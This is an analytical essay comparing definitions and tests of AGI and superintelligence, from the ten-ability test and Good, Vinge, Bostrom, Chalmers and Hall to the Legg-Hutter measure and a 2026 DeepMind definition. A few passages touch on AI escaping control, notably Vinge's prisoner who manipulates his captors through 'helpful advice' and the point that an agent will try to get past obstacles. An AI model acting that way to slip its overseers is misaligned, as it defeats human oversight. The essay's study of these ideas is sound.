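Other researchers who start from the same theory have chosen different weights. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives half of its generality score to sensing and movement. A system with every cognitive ability and no body would score 50% under that rule, but it could score 100% on the ten-ability test.

Even the number of domains affects the weights. One version of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory has 16 broad abilities and counts long-term storage and retrieval as one. Hendrycks and colleagues split it into two domains, so long-term memory accounts for 20 points instead of 10. GPT-5 would have scored 61% if they had combined the two and weighted the nine domains equally, or 52% if they had kept ten domains and doubled the weight of memory storage.

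These differences are modest and affect only the measure of progress. A system must earn every point to score 100%, so the weights cannot change whether it counts as an AGI. They matter more to a funder who pays for each additional point, because a team would then have a reason to work on whichever domain was cheapest to improve.

Aguilera Briones points out that psychologists settled on the theory's domains before anyone used them to judge AI, so a developer cannot quietly drop the ones in which its system does badly. But researchers chose the weights and adapted the tests for AI, and those choices don't have the same independent support.

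Hendrycks and colleagues weaken their own case for adding up points by comparing a mind to an engine, whose power depends on its weakest parts. If the comparison is right, a system with perfect mathematics and no memory should get little credit for the mathematics, but a simple total gives it the full ten points for that ability.

### Using human tests on machines

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory describes how people differ from one another, and its categories may not fit machines. Someone who writes good essays can almost certainly tell which letter is missing from "do_r", so a psychologist has no need to check. GPT-4 earned full points for writing but none for recognising letters, which was harder for it because it processes text in chunks that are often longer than a letter.

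Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that their test does not depend on such inferences, because testers check each narrow ability separately. That answers the objection for letters and essays, but the same problem arises within each ability, because a tester still has to judge it from a few examples. The researchers therefore tell testers not to treat success on a particular set of questions as proof, and to reword questions in case a developer has trained its system on the originals.

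They also cite studies in which many abilities of AI systems improved as training used more computing power. This suggests that machine abilities have a common cause, as human ones may, but it does not show that they fall into the same ten groups.

Researchers who study human cognition disagree about how to group its abilities. Burnell and colleagues also list ten, including attention, metacognition, executive functions and social cognition. None of these is a domain for Hendrycks and colleagues, who spread social skills over several domains and give theory of mind 2 points out of 100 and planning 1. A system that could not plan would lose one point on their test, whereas Burnell and colleagues would record a serious weakness in one of ten faculties. Burnell and colleagues call their list a starting point and accept that some parts of human cognition may not matter for machines.

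One part of the ten-ability test seems to go beyond its own definition. The test gives three points for generating images and short videos, such as a picture of a golden retriever in a park or a clip of someone typing. Few well-educated adults could do this without a camera, so a machine could match such an adult and still lose points.

Aguilera Briones notes that the definition also leaves unclear whether a system qualifies if it performs well only when someone prompts it. A person with a degree starts some tasks without instructions, but most psychological tests don't require this.

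### Tools that stand in for an ability

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for ways a system uses a strength to cover a weakness. A model that cannot store new memories may reread a very long record of earlier work each time it answers. This takes a lot of computation, and they argue that it fails on tasks that build up information over days or weeks. A model that often invents facts may search for them online. This improves its answers but does not give it a memory of its private conversations.

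One reply is that users care about the result. People keep diaries and look things up, and an employer does not mind whether an assistant remembers an appointment or writes it down. Burnell and colleagues take this view and recommend testing the whole system, including its tools. The 2023 DeepMind principles are consistent with it, since they exclude questions about how a system does a task.

The disagreement could change a score on the ten-ability test by up to ten points. The test's memory tasks include recalling an address that the user mentioned earlier that day and repeating a grocery list. A program could do both by saving notes and searching them, even if the model behind it learned nothing. If notes count, a system with GPT-5's other abilities might score as much as 67%, instead of 57%. Excluding notes would make the test partly about how a system works.

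A fair compromise is to test the system with and without its tools. A buyer needs the result with tools because it shows how the system will perform in use. A developer also needs the result without tools because it shows what the system would lose if a search failed or its notes grew too long to search well.

### Above the human range

Both scales lose detail near the top. Level 5 covers both a machine slightly better than the best human and one enormously better. Evaluators would also find it hard to show that a system has reached Level 5. If a system outperformed all 300 adults in a random sample, they could say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1% of adults would beat it. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to match the best person in the sample, but noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to measure. Chess ratings identify the best players, but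 most skills have no such ranking.

Systems reach the top of the ten-ability test's scale earlier. GPT-5 already had all ten points for mathematics in 2025. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) mentions later AI runs that produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs that a computer can check. A system capable of that would receive the same ten points as GPT-5. The jaggedness index has a similar limit because it caps scores. With a cap of three standard deviations above the human average, a system that scored four standard deviations above average at everything would have an index of zero, and so would one whose scores ranged from four to forty.

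Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, object to using people as the standard at all. They argue that humans are specialists in the tasks that mattered for their survival, and feel general only because they cannot see their own blind spots. Even Magnus Carlsen, who is superb at chess by human standards, plays poorly compared with ordinary chess software. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk replied that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a human brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited amounts of all three and can handle only a tiny share of possible problems.

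They are probably right about real people, but this hardly weakens either scale. Hendrycks and colleagues want a machine with the range of an educated adult, and such a machine is possible whether or not that range counts as "general". Goldfeder and colleagues also call the DeepMind framework unfeasible, arguing that no system with finite resources could perform well at so vast a range of tasks. But the framework requires good performance only on most of the cognitive tasks that people do, and people do them with finite resources.

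Their proposal to measure how quickly a system learns is more useful, because no list of tasks is ever complete. Evaluators can time how long a system takes to master a task it has not seen before, even one that no human can do. The ten-ability test gives points for retaining new information and inferring an unstated rule, but none of its domains covers how quickly a system learns a new job.

A score that stops at the human level is not a serious problem for a project whose goal is human-level AI. A project that intends to go further needs another standard before its system reaches that level. Genewein and colleagues, for example, compare superintelligence with large organisations instead of individuals. Safety teams may need another standard sooner. Hendrycks and colleagues define several dangerous kinds of AI separately from AGI and say that they could arrive before it. These include AI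 that could create a pandemic pathogen and AI that could carry out a complex cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

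## Early descriptions of minds above the human level: Good, Vinge, Bostrom, Chalmers and Hall

Several writers tried to describe minds above the human level long before any machine approached the top of the human range. I. J. Good did so in 1965, and the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge in 1993. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Chalmers and the AI researcher J. Storrs Hall later added their own terms. None of them had such a mind to examine, so they defined it by comparison with people, organisations and animals.

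### Better than everyone at everything

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The machine must be far better than the best human at every intellectual activity. This is a strict definition, since a machine would fail to meet it if even one diplomat could negotiate nearly as well.

Good argued from this definition that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, since designing machines is an intellectual activity, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Chalmers and Yudkowsky both quote the passage without that condition.

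Good's definition requires a machine to far surpass any person at every intellectual activity, but his argument requires much less. A machine that was excellent at designing machines could start an intelligence explosion even if it was bad at diplomacy. However, Good compares the machine with individuals, and teams design computers. A machine that was better than every individual engineer might still be worse than all of them working together, unless "far surpass" means far enough to beat a team.

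El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, complain that writers often use "AGI", "superintelligence" and "ultraintelligence" interchangeably. Their own definition of ultraintelligence includes the ability to improve its own architecture. Good had inferred that ability from his definition, so their definition makes his conclusion true by stipulation.

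Bostrom's definitions are looser. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, an essay from the 1990s, he describes an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", from science to social skills. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes one that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". A machine could meet either definition even if a human diplomat outperformed it at diplomacy, but evaluators would have to decide how many such exceptions to allow. The later definition also omits "the best", so a machine that far exceeded typical lawyers but only equaled the best ones could meet that definition's standard in law without meeting the earlier one.

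Bostrom also allows for superintelligence in a single domain. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, give the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

### Faster minds and better minds

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, divides superhuman minds into two kinds. The first, "weak superhumanity", is a human-like mind that runs faster. He asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than the reader does. One week for the masters would be about 19,000 years for the prisoner, who would have time to devise "helpful advice" that incidentally led to their release.

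Strong superhumanity goes beyond running a human-like mind faster. Vinge admits that it is hard to be more precise, but he gives the example of a dog's mind running at very high speed. It might live through a thousand years of experience without arriving at a single human insight, though the result might be different if someone rewired it first. This defines strong superhumanity negatively, as whatever speed alone cannot supply, but Vinge also suggests that strongly superhuman minds could exchange information far faster than speech allows, and could copy and merge parts of themselves.

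Bostrom's 2014 book describes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence, as Pablo summarises it in the Effective Altruism Forum entry *Speed superintelligence*, can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing system across many general domains. A quality superintelligence thinks much better than people do, whatever its speed or numbers. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* says that corporations come closest to the collective form, though Bostrom reserves the term for systems much more powerful than any current human group. Collective superintelligence is thus measured against the best existing organisation, and the standard rises as organisations improve.

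The speed form of superintelligence does not clearly meet Bostrom's general definition. A typical mind given a thousand years would surpass experts wherever extra time helps, but Vinge's example of a sped-up dog mind is a reason to doubt that time helps with everything.

Speed and quality are also hard to separate. With enough paper, a person can carry out the steps of any computer program by hand, and so could in principle reproduce a smarter machine's reasoning slowly. But if a chip executes a billion steps a second and a person needs ten seconds for each, one second of the chip's work would take the person more than 300 years. Chalmers (2012), in *The Singularity: A Reply*, imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. If there were 300 geniuses, the being would work about 47 billion times as fast as one of them.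 Chalmers thinks it would be at least as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs, even if its algorithms were no better than a person's. He suggests measuring gains in speed and gains in algorithms separately, then stipulating which ones count as intelligence.

### Steps and stages

Chalmers argues for an intelligence explosion in steps, using the labels AI, AI+ and AI++. The blog Rationally Speaking (2009) complained that he had refused to define any of them in a talk. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, defines all three:

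- **AI** is at least as intelligent as an average human.
- **AI+** is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- **AI++**, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

Chalmers compares AI with the average human but AI+ with the most intelligent human, so moving from AI to AI+ means crossing the whole upper half of the human range. He allows decades for this, which is consistent with how long computers took to cross the human range in chess. He also stipulates that a gain in speed alone is not a gain in intelligence.

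Hall, in *Kinds of Minds*, a chapter of his book *Beyond AI*, names the stages of AI with Greek prefixes. Hypohuman AI is below the human level and under human rule. Diahuman AI is crossing the range of human intelligence. Epihuman AI is just above the range of individual humans but still continuous with it. Hall compares it to the ten smartest people one knows, without their egos, each copied a hundred times and all working on one project. Hyperhuman AI is like a thousand tightly integrated epihuman AIs, and could substantially outdo the human scientific community at any task. Two more terms describe how an AI relates to humans and apply at any level. Parahuman AI is built to work alongside people, and allohuman AI differs from them in its senses or motives.

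Hall rejects "human-equivalent" as misleading because AI was already beyond the human scale in chess but had not reached it in reading and writing. He rejects "transhuman" because it refers to people whom technology has enhanced. His alternative, "diahuman", avoids the first problem by describing a phase of AI development, and only by extension a particular system. Reading and writing are now a dated example of a missing ability, but GPT-5's failure to store long-term memories illustrates the same unevenness. "Human-equivalent" is also hard to avoid, and Hall himself writes of "human-equivalent robots" when he discusses the cost of labour.

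Hall's figures for epihuman AI need some correction. He expects Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power for a given price, to make human-level software a thousand times faster within ten years. That requires a doubling every year. If computing power doubled every two years, the rate Chalmers uses as an example, the software would be only 32 times faster after ten years. Hall also says that a mind a thousand times faster than a person's could read an average book in one second, which implies that a person reads one in about 17 minutes. His estimate of ten minutes for a college course is more realistic, because it corresponds to about 167 hours of human work.

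The vocabularies disagree even about a simple case. Suppose a program thinks exactly like one very bright person, but a thousand times as fast.

| Writer | How the program would probably be classified |
|---|---|
| Good | Not ultraintelligent, if other people are still better at some activities |
| Vinge | Weakly superhuman |
| Bostrom | A speed superintelligence |
| Chalmers | AI, but not AI+, because extra speed alone does not count as extra intelligence |
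| Hall | Epihuman |

A laboratory that announced "superintelligence" on the strength of this program would be right in Bostrom's terms and wrong in Chalmers's.

### Which definitions could be tested

One activity at which a person does better would refute a claim that a machine meets Good's definition, but confirming the claim is hard because an evaluator would have to compare the machine with the best person at every intellectual activity. To test for Vinge's weak superhumanity, an evaluator would first have to show that the mind was human-equivalent, which is the difficult part, and then measure its speed. Hall says an epihuman AI could stand in for a fairly sizeable company or an academic field, so evaluators could give it that work and compare the results. They could also compare his hyperhuman AI and Bostrom's collective superintelligence with real organisations, although the tests would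 be enormous.

Chalmers's first two levels require a way to rank minds by intelligence. AI++ also requires a way to measure how far apart they are, which a ranking doesn't provide. Suppose a scale gives a mouse 1, the most intelligent human 100 and a machine 199. The machine is as far above the human as the human is above the mouse, so it qualifies as AI++. On a second scale, which uses the base-10 logarithm of each score, the mouse has 0, the human 2 and the machine about 2.3, so the machine has covered only 15% of the required distance. Both scales rank the three in the same order, and no test of the machine would show which scale is right.

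Chalmers recognises that whether his argument succeeds can depend on how intelligence is measured. He restricts it to measures that match intuitive judgments of intelligence, or sets a fixed multiple, such as 100 times the human level. But people have little basis for intuitions about minds that nobody has met, and a multiple requires a scale with a meaningful zero. The terms AI++, quality superintelligence and strong superhumanity therefore refer to intelligence above the human level without specifying a level that evaluators could recognise.

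Existing intelligence tests would be of little help in measuring minds above the human level. Vinge wrote in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good computer workstation could probably get the maximum score on any written intelligence test.

This vagueness also makes forecasts hard to judge. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. If a company claims to have built it in 2029, people could disagree about whether he was right. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not exist by the end of the twentieth century, but his definition is strict enough to show that he was wrong.

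### Predicting a mind smarter than one's own

Vinge reported that science-fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future" when they tried to imagine a world with superhuman minds. An argument from chess explains why. An amateur who could predict every move a champion would make in any position could play those moves and be as good as the champion. So if the champion is better, the amateur must be unable to predict some of the champion's moves. Likewise, anyone who could predict all of a smarter agent's choices in another domain would be as smart as that agent there.

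The argument rules out only complete prediction in advance. An amateur may foresee many of the champion's moves, such as an obvious recapture, but missing a few is enough to lose track of the game. Someone who predicts each move with 80% accuracy has about one chance in 7,500 of predicting 40 in a row, if their errors are independent. Understanding a move afterwards is also easier than finding it. Similarly, Hall believes people could understand any particular thing a hyperhuman AI did, and could follow its progress in general terms without being able to predict it, much as most people now follow technology.

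The standard reply is that people can predict results without predicting moves. Under the usual chess rating formula, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% of the available points. This forecast depends on the players' relative strength, the rules of the game and the assumption that the stronger player wants to win. It fails if, for example, the stronger player is a parent letting a child win.

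Vinge makes this kind of prediction in his story of the prisoner, where he expects the prisoner to get out but doesn't say what advice would do it. His wall is therefore less opaque than the phrase suggests, at least when people know what an agent wants and roughly what it can do, though prediction is much harder without that knowledge. Murray Shanahan, a commentator on Chalmers's article, suggested that superintelligent beings might move beyond ordinary philosophical reflection, and he gave them views close to his own. Chalmers jokes that by the same reasoning they will certainly agree with him about consciousness. He thinks it more likely that they will have insights nobody has anticipated.

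Enrico Fermi also predicted an overall result without its details when he built the first nuclear reactor in 1942. Yudkowsky (2013) describes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* how Fermi stacked layers of uranium and graphite bricks, having calculated that the chain reaction would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers. Fermi didn't need to track each neutron to predict that their number would keep rising. It doubled every two minutes until his team shut the reactor down 28 minutes later. But Fermi understood neutrons and uranium well, and Yudkowsky says nobody has comparable knowledge of how hard it is to improve intelligence. Yudkowsky hopes only for rougher predictions, such as whether self-improvement would speed up or fizzle out.

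### What a designer can specify

The designer of a chess program can specify the goal of winning and limits such as the rules, the clock and the hardware. The designer can also require a result, such as scoring 75% against the world champion. But if the designer chose every move in advance, the program would play no better than the designer. Similarly, someone who wants a better bridge than any engineer could design can specify the load, the cost and the lifespan, but has to leave the method open. The relative-ability ladder on the LessWrong wiki also classifies systems by results.

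This approach works best when people can recognise success. A finished chess game has a clear result, and a computer can check a formal proof that no human could have found. It works less well for a social policy whose effects take fifty years to appear, because people have to decide whether to trust the machine before they can check the outcome.

Limits are also harder to enforce outside a game. A chess program cannot make an illegal move if the board rejects it, but an AI acting in the world may find a way around an obstacle. Yudkowsky points out that uranium bricks don't push a control rod back out of a reactor, whereas a rational agent will try to get past any obstacle unless its preferences forbid it. Vinge thought that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would also make it clearly less able, so competition would favour more dangerous machines. He didn't say how large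 this loss of ability would be. It would presumably vary with the rule, since banning one method reduces ability only a little if other methods work as well.

Specifying a goal is not enough to predict the outcome. Anyone who predicts that a chess program will win is assuming that it pursues the goal its designer intended. A skilled program with a slightly different goal would produce a different result just as reliably.

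The internal workings of later machines may be the hardest part to predict. In the abstract of his 1965 paper, Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but he declined to guess what principles later machines would use, because ultraintelligent machines would design them. Today's leading AI systems are large artificial neural networks, so his expectation about the first machine looks reasonable even though his date was wrong. A project can therefore plan its own system in detail, but it has much less reason to rely on safeguards that work only if every successor shares its design.

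### Whether intelligence is a single scale

Some critics deny that intelligence is a single quantity that a machine could have more of. Qualia Computing's *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2016) calls intelligence a "folk concept". It describes *g*, the general factor that psychologists infer from people's scores on different tests, as a statistical artefact of culture-bound IQ tests. It also mentions Howard Gardner's alternative theory of separate musical, spatial, interpersonal and other intelligences. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* calls Bostrom's treatment of the nature of intelligence the biggest problem with his argument.

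Chalmers distinguishes several doubts about the concept of intelligence. There may be no single thing called intelligence, even in humans. If there is, the concept may not extend to machines. Abilities that are correlated in people may also not be correlated in machines. The uneven abilities of current AI systems suggest that this last doubt is at least partly right.

These doubts affect some definitions more than others. Good compares the machine with people one activity at a time, and Bostrom's general definition compares them by domain, so neither needs a single scale. Chalmers's levels require such a scale, and AI++ also requires the distances on it to be meaningful. Definitions that avoid a scale leave many machines unranked, because each is better than people at some activities and worse at others.

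Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) try to avoid a human-centred concept by defining intelligence as efficient optimization across domains, meaning the ability to achieve many kinds of goals with few resources. This definition can apply to any machine, but anyone who wants a single score from it must still decide how much each domain counts, as Legg and Hutter did with their mathematical measure.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure humans devise will be so human-centred that it distorts what it is meant to measure. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, so an explosion in it would still matter. That is a good answer for a project to build a machine that does useful work, but it doesn't show that the measure ranks minds in general.

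Chalmers also offers a version of his argument that doesn't mention intelligence at all. It needs two abilities, which he calls G and H. G is an ability that helps a system create other systems with more of the same ability, and programming might be an example. H is an ability that people care about, such as a kind of scientific reasoning. Chalmers assumes that:

1. People can create a system with more G than they have.
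2. Whenever one system has more G than another, the best system it can create is better in at least the same proportion.
3. A high enough level of G guarantees any given level of H.

Suppose people create a system with 1.1 times their own G. By the second assumption, that system can create one with at least 1.1² times human G, and the nth generation can reach 1.1ⁿ times human G. A hundredfold increase takes 49 generations. If H becomes extraordinary only after G increases a thousandfold, reaching that point takes 73 generations. Chalmers adds that the process happens only if nothing, such as a disaster or a decision not to build successors, prevents the systems from using these abilities.

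The second assumption, which Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, could easily fail. If a 10% gain led to a 5% gain in the next generation, then a 2.5% gain, and so on, the total gain would never exceed about 21%. Chalmers thinks this is unlikely, because small differences in design ability among people seem to produce large differences in what they design, but he has no proof.

The dispute about a single scale also applies to the new argument's third assumption. Chalmers says it is an open question how far abilities rise together, and he finds such a rise more plausible for scientific ability than for happiness. The evidence from current systems is mixed, since GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 in most of the ten tested domains but not in memory storage.

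Chalmers also offers a weaker assumption, that G brings the ability to create other systems that have H, even if it doesn't bring H itself. For example, a system that is brilliant at programming but has no long-term memory might design another with excellent long-term memory. This assumption is easier to believe, but it makes each further ability depend on a decision to build it. A project that relied on it would have to specify the abilities it wanted, since a machine far better than people at programming could remain ordinary at everything else.

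## Google DeepMind's 2026 definition of superintelligence

Chalmers's AI++ requires a scale on which the distance between two minds is meaningful. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a mathematical scale in 2007, and both are among the fourteen researchers who wrote *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein et al., released June 2026, revised November 2026). Genewein and colleagues use the Legg-Hutter measure to justify rather loose definitions of AGI and superintelligence. They then make the definition of superintelligence concrete by specifying a number of people, a number of years and a level of technology.

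Google DeepMind's 2026 paper describes AGI as roughly as intelligent as a single human, meaning median human level on most cognitive tasks. It equates this with "Competent AGI" in the DeepMind levels, although those levels compare systems with skilled adults, not people in general. It predicts that the first AGI will be superhuman at many tasks, because current systems already are and mainly lack generality.

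Genewein and colleagues define artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AI that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks of human interest. This excludes AlphaGo and AlphaFold, which are superhuman only at Go and at predicting the shapes of proteins. A single ASI may consist of millions of copies working in parallel, and they compare it with groups so that they don't have to decide whether the copies are one mind or many. The comparison group is whichever people, drawn from the whole population, would do best at the task. That might be one champion for a chess game and a large organisation for a spacecraft. Bostrom compared collective superintelligence with existing organisations, but Genewein and colleagues assume a well-coordinated one, so their standard is probably higher.

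### The Legg-Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a definition of intelligence that covers humans and machines alike. They consider an agent that repeatedly takes an action and receives an observation and a reward from its environment. The agent's intelligence is its expected reward, averaged over a vast range of environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

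- **π** is the agent, described by how it chooses its next action from everything it has observed so far.
- **μ** is an environment, meaning a set of rules that determines what the agent observes and when it receives a reward.
- **E** is the set of all computable environments, which are those that a computer program could simulate.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
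- **K(μ)** is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.
- **Υ(π)** is the agent's score.

A toy version with three environments shows the effect of the weights. The program lengths are invented, and real ones would be much longer. The first agent always presses the left button, the second learns simple patterns, and the third can solve a maze but presses buttons at random.

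| Environment | Length | Weight | Left-presser's reward | Pattern learner's reward | Maze solver's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The left button always pays | 3 bits | 1/8 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| The buttons pay in turn, starting with the left | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| The exit of a maze pays | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| **Score** | | | **0.141** | **0.147** | **0.079** |

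The maze is the hardest of the three environments, but solving it perfectly adds only 0.001 to the score. The left-presser does almost as well as the learner because there are so few environments. Suppose we add a fourth, also three bits long, in which the right button always gives the reward. The left-presser earns nothing there and stays at 0.141, while the learner earns 0.95 again and rises to 0.266. Over all computable environments, a fixed habit that works in one fails in another, so a high score requires learning. Complex environments also matter more than the maze suggests, because there are so many of them.

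### AIXI, the upper limit

Hutter had earlier described an agent called AIXI, which by definition gets the highest possible score. Genewein and colleagues treat AIXI as the end point of the scale and call it Universal AI.

AIXI starts by assigning a probability to every computable environment it might be in, with higher probabilities for simpler ones. After each observation, it updates these probabilities, finds the plan with the highest expected reward, takes the first action of that plan, and repeats. Suppose the button worlds are the only possibilities left and AIXI presses left. If it gets a reward, this rules out the world in which only the right button gives one. The remaining weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so AIXI gives the "always left" world a probability of 80% and the alternating world 20%. If it presses left again and gets another reward, only "always left" remains. AIXI needs no separate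 instruction to explore, because information that leads to more reward later raises the expected reward of the plans that gather it.

No agent gets a higher weighted average than AIXI, but a specialised program could still beat it on a particular benchmark. AIXI is also a learning procedure, so the fair comparison is with the method developers use to train a model. To compare AIXI with a finished model, evaluators would first have to imagine giving AIXI the same training data.

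Nobody can build AIXI or calculate an agent's exact score, because both depend on knowing the shortest program for each environment. Running every shorter program and checking its output can't reliably identify the shortest one, because some programs would run forever and Alan Turing proved that no general method can identify all the programs that never stop. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the measure as "only asymptotically computable". More computing power can bring an estimate closer to the true score, but no finite calculation is sure to reach it. The simplest approximations of AIXI also need rapidly growing amounts of computing power to improve steadily.

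Genewein and colleagues compare the theory to thermodynamics, which does not explain how to build an engine. The theory does show that intelligence, measured this way, has an upper limit. But it gives little idea of how far above human intelligence that limit is, since nobody has calculated a human's score either.

### Objections to the measure

Legg and Hutter wrote that a definition of intelligence should ideally be "practically realisable as an effective intelligence test". Their own definition falls short of that standard. Genewein and colleagues reply that they don't use the measure literally, but to show what happens as one judges intelligence by wider and wider sets of tasks. This is a fair reply, but it gives up the precision that was the formula's main attraction.

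A second objection is to the preference for simplicity, which Legg and Hutter justify with Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses their idea of judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects this justification. The paper is about decisions with missing data, where the principle is easiest to doubt. Suppose half the patients in a drug trial drop out, and 60% of those who remain recover. The simplest hypothesis is that the dropouts recovered at the same rate, which would make the overall rate 60%. But the data are consistent with any overall rate from 30% to 80%, and the simplicity of the 60% hypothesis gives a doctor no obvious reason to favour it.

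One answer to the objection is that AIXI keeps every hypothesis that fits the data, not only the simplest. In the drug trial, though, no further data arrive, so the starting weights determine the conclusion. Another answer is that some preference of this kind is unavoidable, because equal weights for infinitely many environments would not add up to a finite total. That explains why the weights must eventually shrink, but not why they must halve with each bit. The objection is therefore strong where data stay missing, and much weaker where an agent can collect more.

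The length of a program also depends on the programming language. A language with a built-in command for chess would make chess a very simple environment. A program of fixed length can translate one language into another, but if that translator is 100 bits long, an environment's weight could differ by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30, which is enough to change which of two agents scores higher. Theorists often disregard the difference because the translator's length is fixed, but Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice of language may matter in practice.

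They also consider the complaint that an average over all computable worlds has little to do with usefulness in this one. Evaluators could restrict the set to tasks of present and future human interest, but under a strict restriction AIXI would lose many of its guarantees. They could instead give such tasks more weight. Either way, someone has to decide which tasks people care about, as designers of ordinary benchmarks do. The formula also lacks a human comparator and a limit on the time or computing power an agent may use, both of which a complete definition needs.

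AIXI also cannot reason about itself or about a rival of the same kind. It considers only computable worlds and is not computable itself, so it cannot represent a world that contains AIXI. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2025 extension of the theory that addresses this limitation, which is useful to them because they think ASI may well consist of many interacting agents.

### A hundred thousand person-years

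Since nobody can calculate the scores, Genewein and colleagues describe the threshold for ASI by comparison with human experts. The system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology. It should also be faster, "say by a factor of 10 or more".

Ten thousand people working for ten years do 100,000 person-years of work, which the machine would have to match within one year. For 50,000 people, the total is 500,000 person-years. Genewein and colleagues compare such a group to an entire specialised research field or a large corporation.

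An AI developer might be able to supply that much labour soon after building an AGI. If an expert works 2,000 hours a year, 100,000 person-years is 200 million hours. An AI running nonstop at human speed works 8,760 hours a year, so about 23,000 copies could do that much work in a year. Genewein and colleagues cite a rough estimate by MacAskill and Moorhouse that the number of AIs developers can run may grow about 25-fold a year. At that rate, a developer who can run 1,000 copies could run 25,000 one year later.

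But more hours of labour do not always produce proportionally more results. An AGI in this sense matches the median person on most tasks, and 23,000 typical adults could not do the work of a research field. Copies of one system may also share the same blind spots, and Genewein and colleagues say it is an open question how much identical systems add to one another. Some work also has to be done in order. For example, a team of any size needs the results of the first experiment before it can design the second.

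The tenfold speed is impossible for some problems. A medical study that follows patients for five years takes five years, and Genewein and colleagues list the pace of physical events among the fundamental limits of ASI. They do not say whether "virtually all tasks" excludes such work or whether the speed requirement applies only to the thinking.

### The moving human baseline

People can do more with better tools, so any comparison with humans changes as technology improves. Genewein and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, people could match an ASI at any task by building one and having it do the task. If that counted, no machine could exceed humans. They rule this out by limiting the human group to 2010 technology and ten years, on the assumption that it could not build an ASI in that time. The Forecasting Research Institute solves a similar problem by holding human performance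 at its 2025 level.

Despite the date, the human side might still include AI. AlphaGo appeared in 2016, so a well-coordinated group that started in 2010 and wanted to win at Go might have built something like it. Before choosing any problems, an evaluator would have to decide whether the experts may invent tools as they work. If they may, then for some tasks the machine has to beat the best specialised AI that people could have built by 2020. If not, the machine is compared with people who spend ten years on a problem without improving their methods, which doesn't happen in any real research field.

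Genewein and colleagues also considered a definition without a date, "human obsolescence", under which a system is an ASI if it performs virtually the same alone as it does together with a large group of people. They set this aside partly because it might be much harder to meet, since people may still improve an AI's results long after it meets the dated definition. They also thought it would encourage people to conclude wrongly that humans were obsolete. Even with nothing left to contribute to the thinking, people could still be needed to decide which results are worth having.

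The second reason is an objection to the name. The rejected definition has a considerable advantage as a test, because evaluators can run both sides of it with real people and present-day tools. It is close to the "efficient" level on LessWrong's ladder, which chess programs have already reached. A test with ten experts and one month would produce a result, though it would not establish that a group of 10,000 had nothing to add.

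### What experiment could check the claim

Nobody could assemble the hypothetical experts in the main definition. At $150,000 a year per person, a group of 10,000 working for ten years would cost $15 billion for a single problem. To show with 95% confidence that a machine wins on more than 95% of problems, evaluators would need it to win on 59 randomly chosen problems in a row, which would require 5.9 million person-years of human work. Even unlimited funding would not be enough, because today's experts can't forget what their fields have learned since 2010. Genewein and colleagues concede that their definition would lead to "completely impractical benchmarks".

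An evaluator could test a system on a past discovery instead of comparing it with the missing group. Demis Hassabis has suggested asking whether an AI with only the information Einstein had in the early 1900s could come up with general relativity, and said in 2025 that the answer was clearly no. Developers would have to train the system only on texts available at that time, since modern training data contains the theory. Even a success would cover only one problem, which the evaluators had chosen knowing it had a solution.

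Testing a machine on a problem that is still open avoids the risk that it has seen the answer. Suppose a large field worked on a question from 2010 to 2020 and failed, and a machine then answers it in a year. The researchers had better technology than the definition allows, which makes the machine's success more impressive, but they also competed with one another and spent much of their time on other questions, which makes it less impressive. The success would be good evidence about that question, but several such successes in mathematics would be little evidence about law or medicine.

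Evaluators could run smaller, easier experiments, comparing a machine with ten experts for a week, then with 100 for a month, to see how its lead changes as the groups grow. But ten experts working for a week provide about a fifth of a person-year, and the full comparison is roughly 500,000 times as large, so a trend from small teams might well not hold at full scale.

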